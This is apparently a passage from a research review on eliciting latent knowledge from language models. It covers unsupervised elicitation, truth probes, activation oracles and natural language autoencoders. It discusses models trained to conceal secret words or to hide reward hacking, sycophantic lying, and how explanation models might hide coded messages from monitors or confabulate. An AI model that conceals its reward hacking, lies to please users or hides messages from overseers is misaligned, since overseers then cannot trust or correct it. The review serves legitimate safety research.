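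A newer method looks for consistency among many answers at once. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) start with a model's own labels for a set of questions, remove contradictions, and train on part of the set to relabel the rest, repeating this until the labels fit together. For small training sets, the resulting labels have worked as well as correct ones. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such methods as regularisation, since the labels that fit together best are those with the shortest description under the pretrained model. The method therefore resembles the complexity penalty and may share its weakness, because labels that follow what people believe can also have a short description.

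Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested many of these methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They took school mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong solution, and added an irrelevant feature to one solution, chosen at random. When the feature was a character's agreement, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and an unusual verb tense by less than 2, so the loss of accuracy seems to depend on how prominent the feature is inside the model.

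In another test, the researchers asked whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct. Every method except groups of probes that combined many principal components produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. No method was reliable across all the tests. The methods also gave political opinions scores about as confident as those for mathematics. The researchers had correct labels throughout, and they used distractions that anybody can see as stand-ins for features that people cannot detect. They warn that without correct labels, such a failure could go unnoticed until it does serious harm.

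### From easy questions to hard ones

The tests in Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues' *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) are the experiments most like the SmartVault. A model learns to predict several measurements of an outcome, and a reporter trains only on examples in which the measurements are right. Researchers then test whether the reporter still predicts the outcome when the measurements are wrong. Mallen and colleagues note that this design never trains the model on the true outcomes, which makes it less like supervising a highly capable system. If a reporter fails, the model may not have learned to work out what happened. Roger and colleagues list a more direct test as future work, in which an AI chooses the actions and researchers measure whether it really succeeds.

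Tests of probes on harder questions are fairly encouraging when the questions are similar to those used in training. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that truth probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision, for example from simple statements to multiple-choice questions. Probes may also work better on larger models. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. Methods trained on the commands themselves scored no more than 0.75 when at least 99% of their training examples were safe. Probes on the quirky models also worked better when the underlying model was more capable.

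Truth probes do worse on kinds of dishonesty that differ from their training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on several datasets using Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe was almost perfect on data like its own, and those trained on five ordinary types of truth worked on one another's data. But these probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and on lies told in a setting that reversed the usual expectation of honesty. A probe trained on the reversed setting scored about 0.28 on the ordinary types, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

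Sycophancy resembles human simulation more closely than Bob's arithmetic mistakes do, so this failure matters for ELK. A probe trained on all the types of lie together did well on each of them, so the network has a shared representation of truth. But finding it required labelled examples of each type, and developers have no labelled examples of deceptions that people cannot detect. In the same work, probes transferred better between sycophancy and ordinary truth in base models than in models trained to chat, so training a model to please people may make the shared representation harder to find.

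*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to improve generalisation by changing what the model learns instead of adding a probe. During training, the model receives information about how good each evaluator is. Developers then ask it to respond as it would for an ideal evaluator. This resembles ARC's advice to vary the quality of the labels. The model might still learn only to imitate a better-informed person.

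### Reporters that answer in words

ARC wanted a reporter that could answer any question, whereas a probe answers only one. Some models now come much closer to ARC's aim. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of four language models to answer questions about activations from the original models. They used about a million examples, in which these oracles had to answer questions about the original model's instructions, classify a text, or predict the words before or after the activations.

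In these examples the text largely determines the answer. An oracle could therefore learn to reconstruct the text from the activations and answer as anyone reading the text would, which would make it a kind of human simulator. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier reader of this type on questions such as which currency a country uses. With activations from a Llama model, the reader was right 64% of the time on average, the same as the Llama model when it saw only the text. For a Ministral model, the figures were 61% with activations and 68% with text. The benchmark could not show that the readers had learned anything from the activations that was not in the text.

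Li and colleagues then invented people and trained some models on their biographies, so they could separately control what the model under study and its reader had learned from training.

| Does the model know the invented facts? | Does the reader know them? | Trained reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 15–33% |
| No | Yes | 12–45% |

A faithful reader would do well in the first two cases and fail in the third. This reader failed in the second case, where it had not already learned the facts, and in the third it reported facts the model had never learned. When both had learned the facts, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so the reader may have got some answers right by chance.

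These experiments also bear on the proposal to penalise reporters that work with many predictors. Ministral models trained to read Llama's activations scored at most 20% on the ordinary questions, compared with 41–84% for a Llama reader. Karvonen and colleagues also cite *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) as evidence that models explain their own computations better than a different model can. But a reader can work with only one model without being honest about it, because each model encodes text in its own way, and a reader that only reconstructs the text would also be specific to one model.

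Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with invented people and an oracle whose training was broader but did not include their biographies. Given only the activations for a sentence with a person's name in it, the oracle answered about 14% of questions correctly on the open models, compared with about 5% without training. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The oracles therefore seem to read a small amount of knowledge that is in neither the text nor their own weights. The open models may not have encoded the facts very reliably, since they answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

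The oracles also had to extract secrets from models that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained to conceal them for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One group of models gives hints about a secret word but never says it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. However, Cywiński and colleagues found that the most effective approach in every setting was to write the beginning of a reply, such as "The secret is", and let the model finish it. Researchers had planted these secrets and could easily check them, and the models could put them into ordinary words, but neither would be true in ARC's worst case.

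An oracle's failure to find something is also weak evidence that it is absent. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) gave an oracle activations from passages in which a model had already stated its answer. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model was going to give, and in 7 when asked what the model was recommending. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) likewise distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and an oracle being able to put it into words. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an earlier test on safety tasks found about half of the oracles' free-text answers too vague to check. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways but report only marginal gains in capability. They also say that oracles remain hard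 to evaluate because they may be reconstructing the text.

### Explanations that a second model can use

Many contest entries rewarded answers that helped another AI guess the predictor's activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained something very similar on Claude models. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a written explanation. Another, the reconstructor, turns the explanation back into an activation ĥ. The verbaliser's reward is

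reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

so it scores best when the reconstruction is exact. Nobody needs to label the explanations. The trained systems accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The Alignment Research Center expected such a pair of models to hide messages in the wording of their explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the wording carried little hidden information. The researchers attribute this to first training the verbaliser to write ordinary summaries and then penalising it for moving too far from them. In early runs without this preparation, some explanations turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers think enough further training would probably produce hidden codes in the prepared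 models too.

Paraphrasing keeps false statements, so these tests would not detect a message encoded in the choice of false details. Such details do carry some information. For example, one explanation of a text about Korean historical records wrongly named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned, which could still help the reconstructor identify the topic. On average, removing false claims harmed reconstruction more when the claims were related to the text than when they were unrelated, and removing true claims harmed it most.

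Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that this problem can grow with training. They trained the same kind of system on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the explanations contained more useful information, but also more unsupported claims and writing defects. The correlation between reconstruction and a combined measure of these faults was between 0.78 and 0.96. In four systems released by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 76% to 93% of claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. Some of those claims could still be true of the model's internal state, which may include conclusions that the text does not state.

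*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) separates information from truth more directly. A scoring model picked the true account of an activation over accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent account of the *same* activation with one, two or four false claims, the model picked the true account only 56–64% of the time. ARC illustrated this weakness with the random-seed reporter.

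Lek and colleagues also show that an explanation can add true information without earning more reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. If an explanation narrows this to east or west, the average of the remaining directions is still zero, so the reconstructor's best estimate doesn't improve. Their alternative also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, so that ruling out north and south can help. This kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims, but it still doesn't reward truth directly.

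These explanations can still reveal information that is missing from a model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. AI investigators given the explanations found the cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data. The choice of layer mattered here too. Explanations from just before the middle of the network mentioned the reward system, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the particular habits it had produced.

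Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, come closest to testing for knowledge that a model has but cannot report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period when a book passage was written, and the native language of a person writing in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, the model did better when it read explanations of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Reconstructing the text would not explain this result. But the researchers knew the right answers from records about the writers, and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. The experiment therefore shows that one model represented more than it could say, but not that it knew things no labeller could judge.

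Explanations became more useful on every test during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, those about a book's period and about mathematical reasoning got worse, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing also tried using an AI judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones, but it could assess only claims it could verify. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague and noncommittal. Using it only for a short final phase gave better results.
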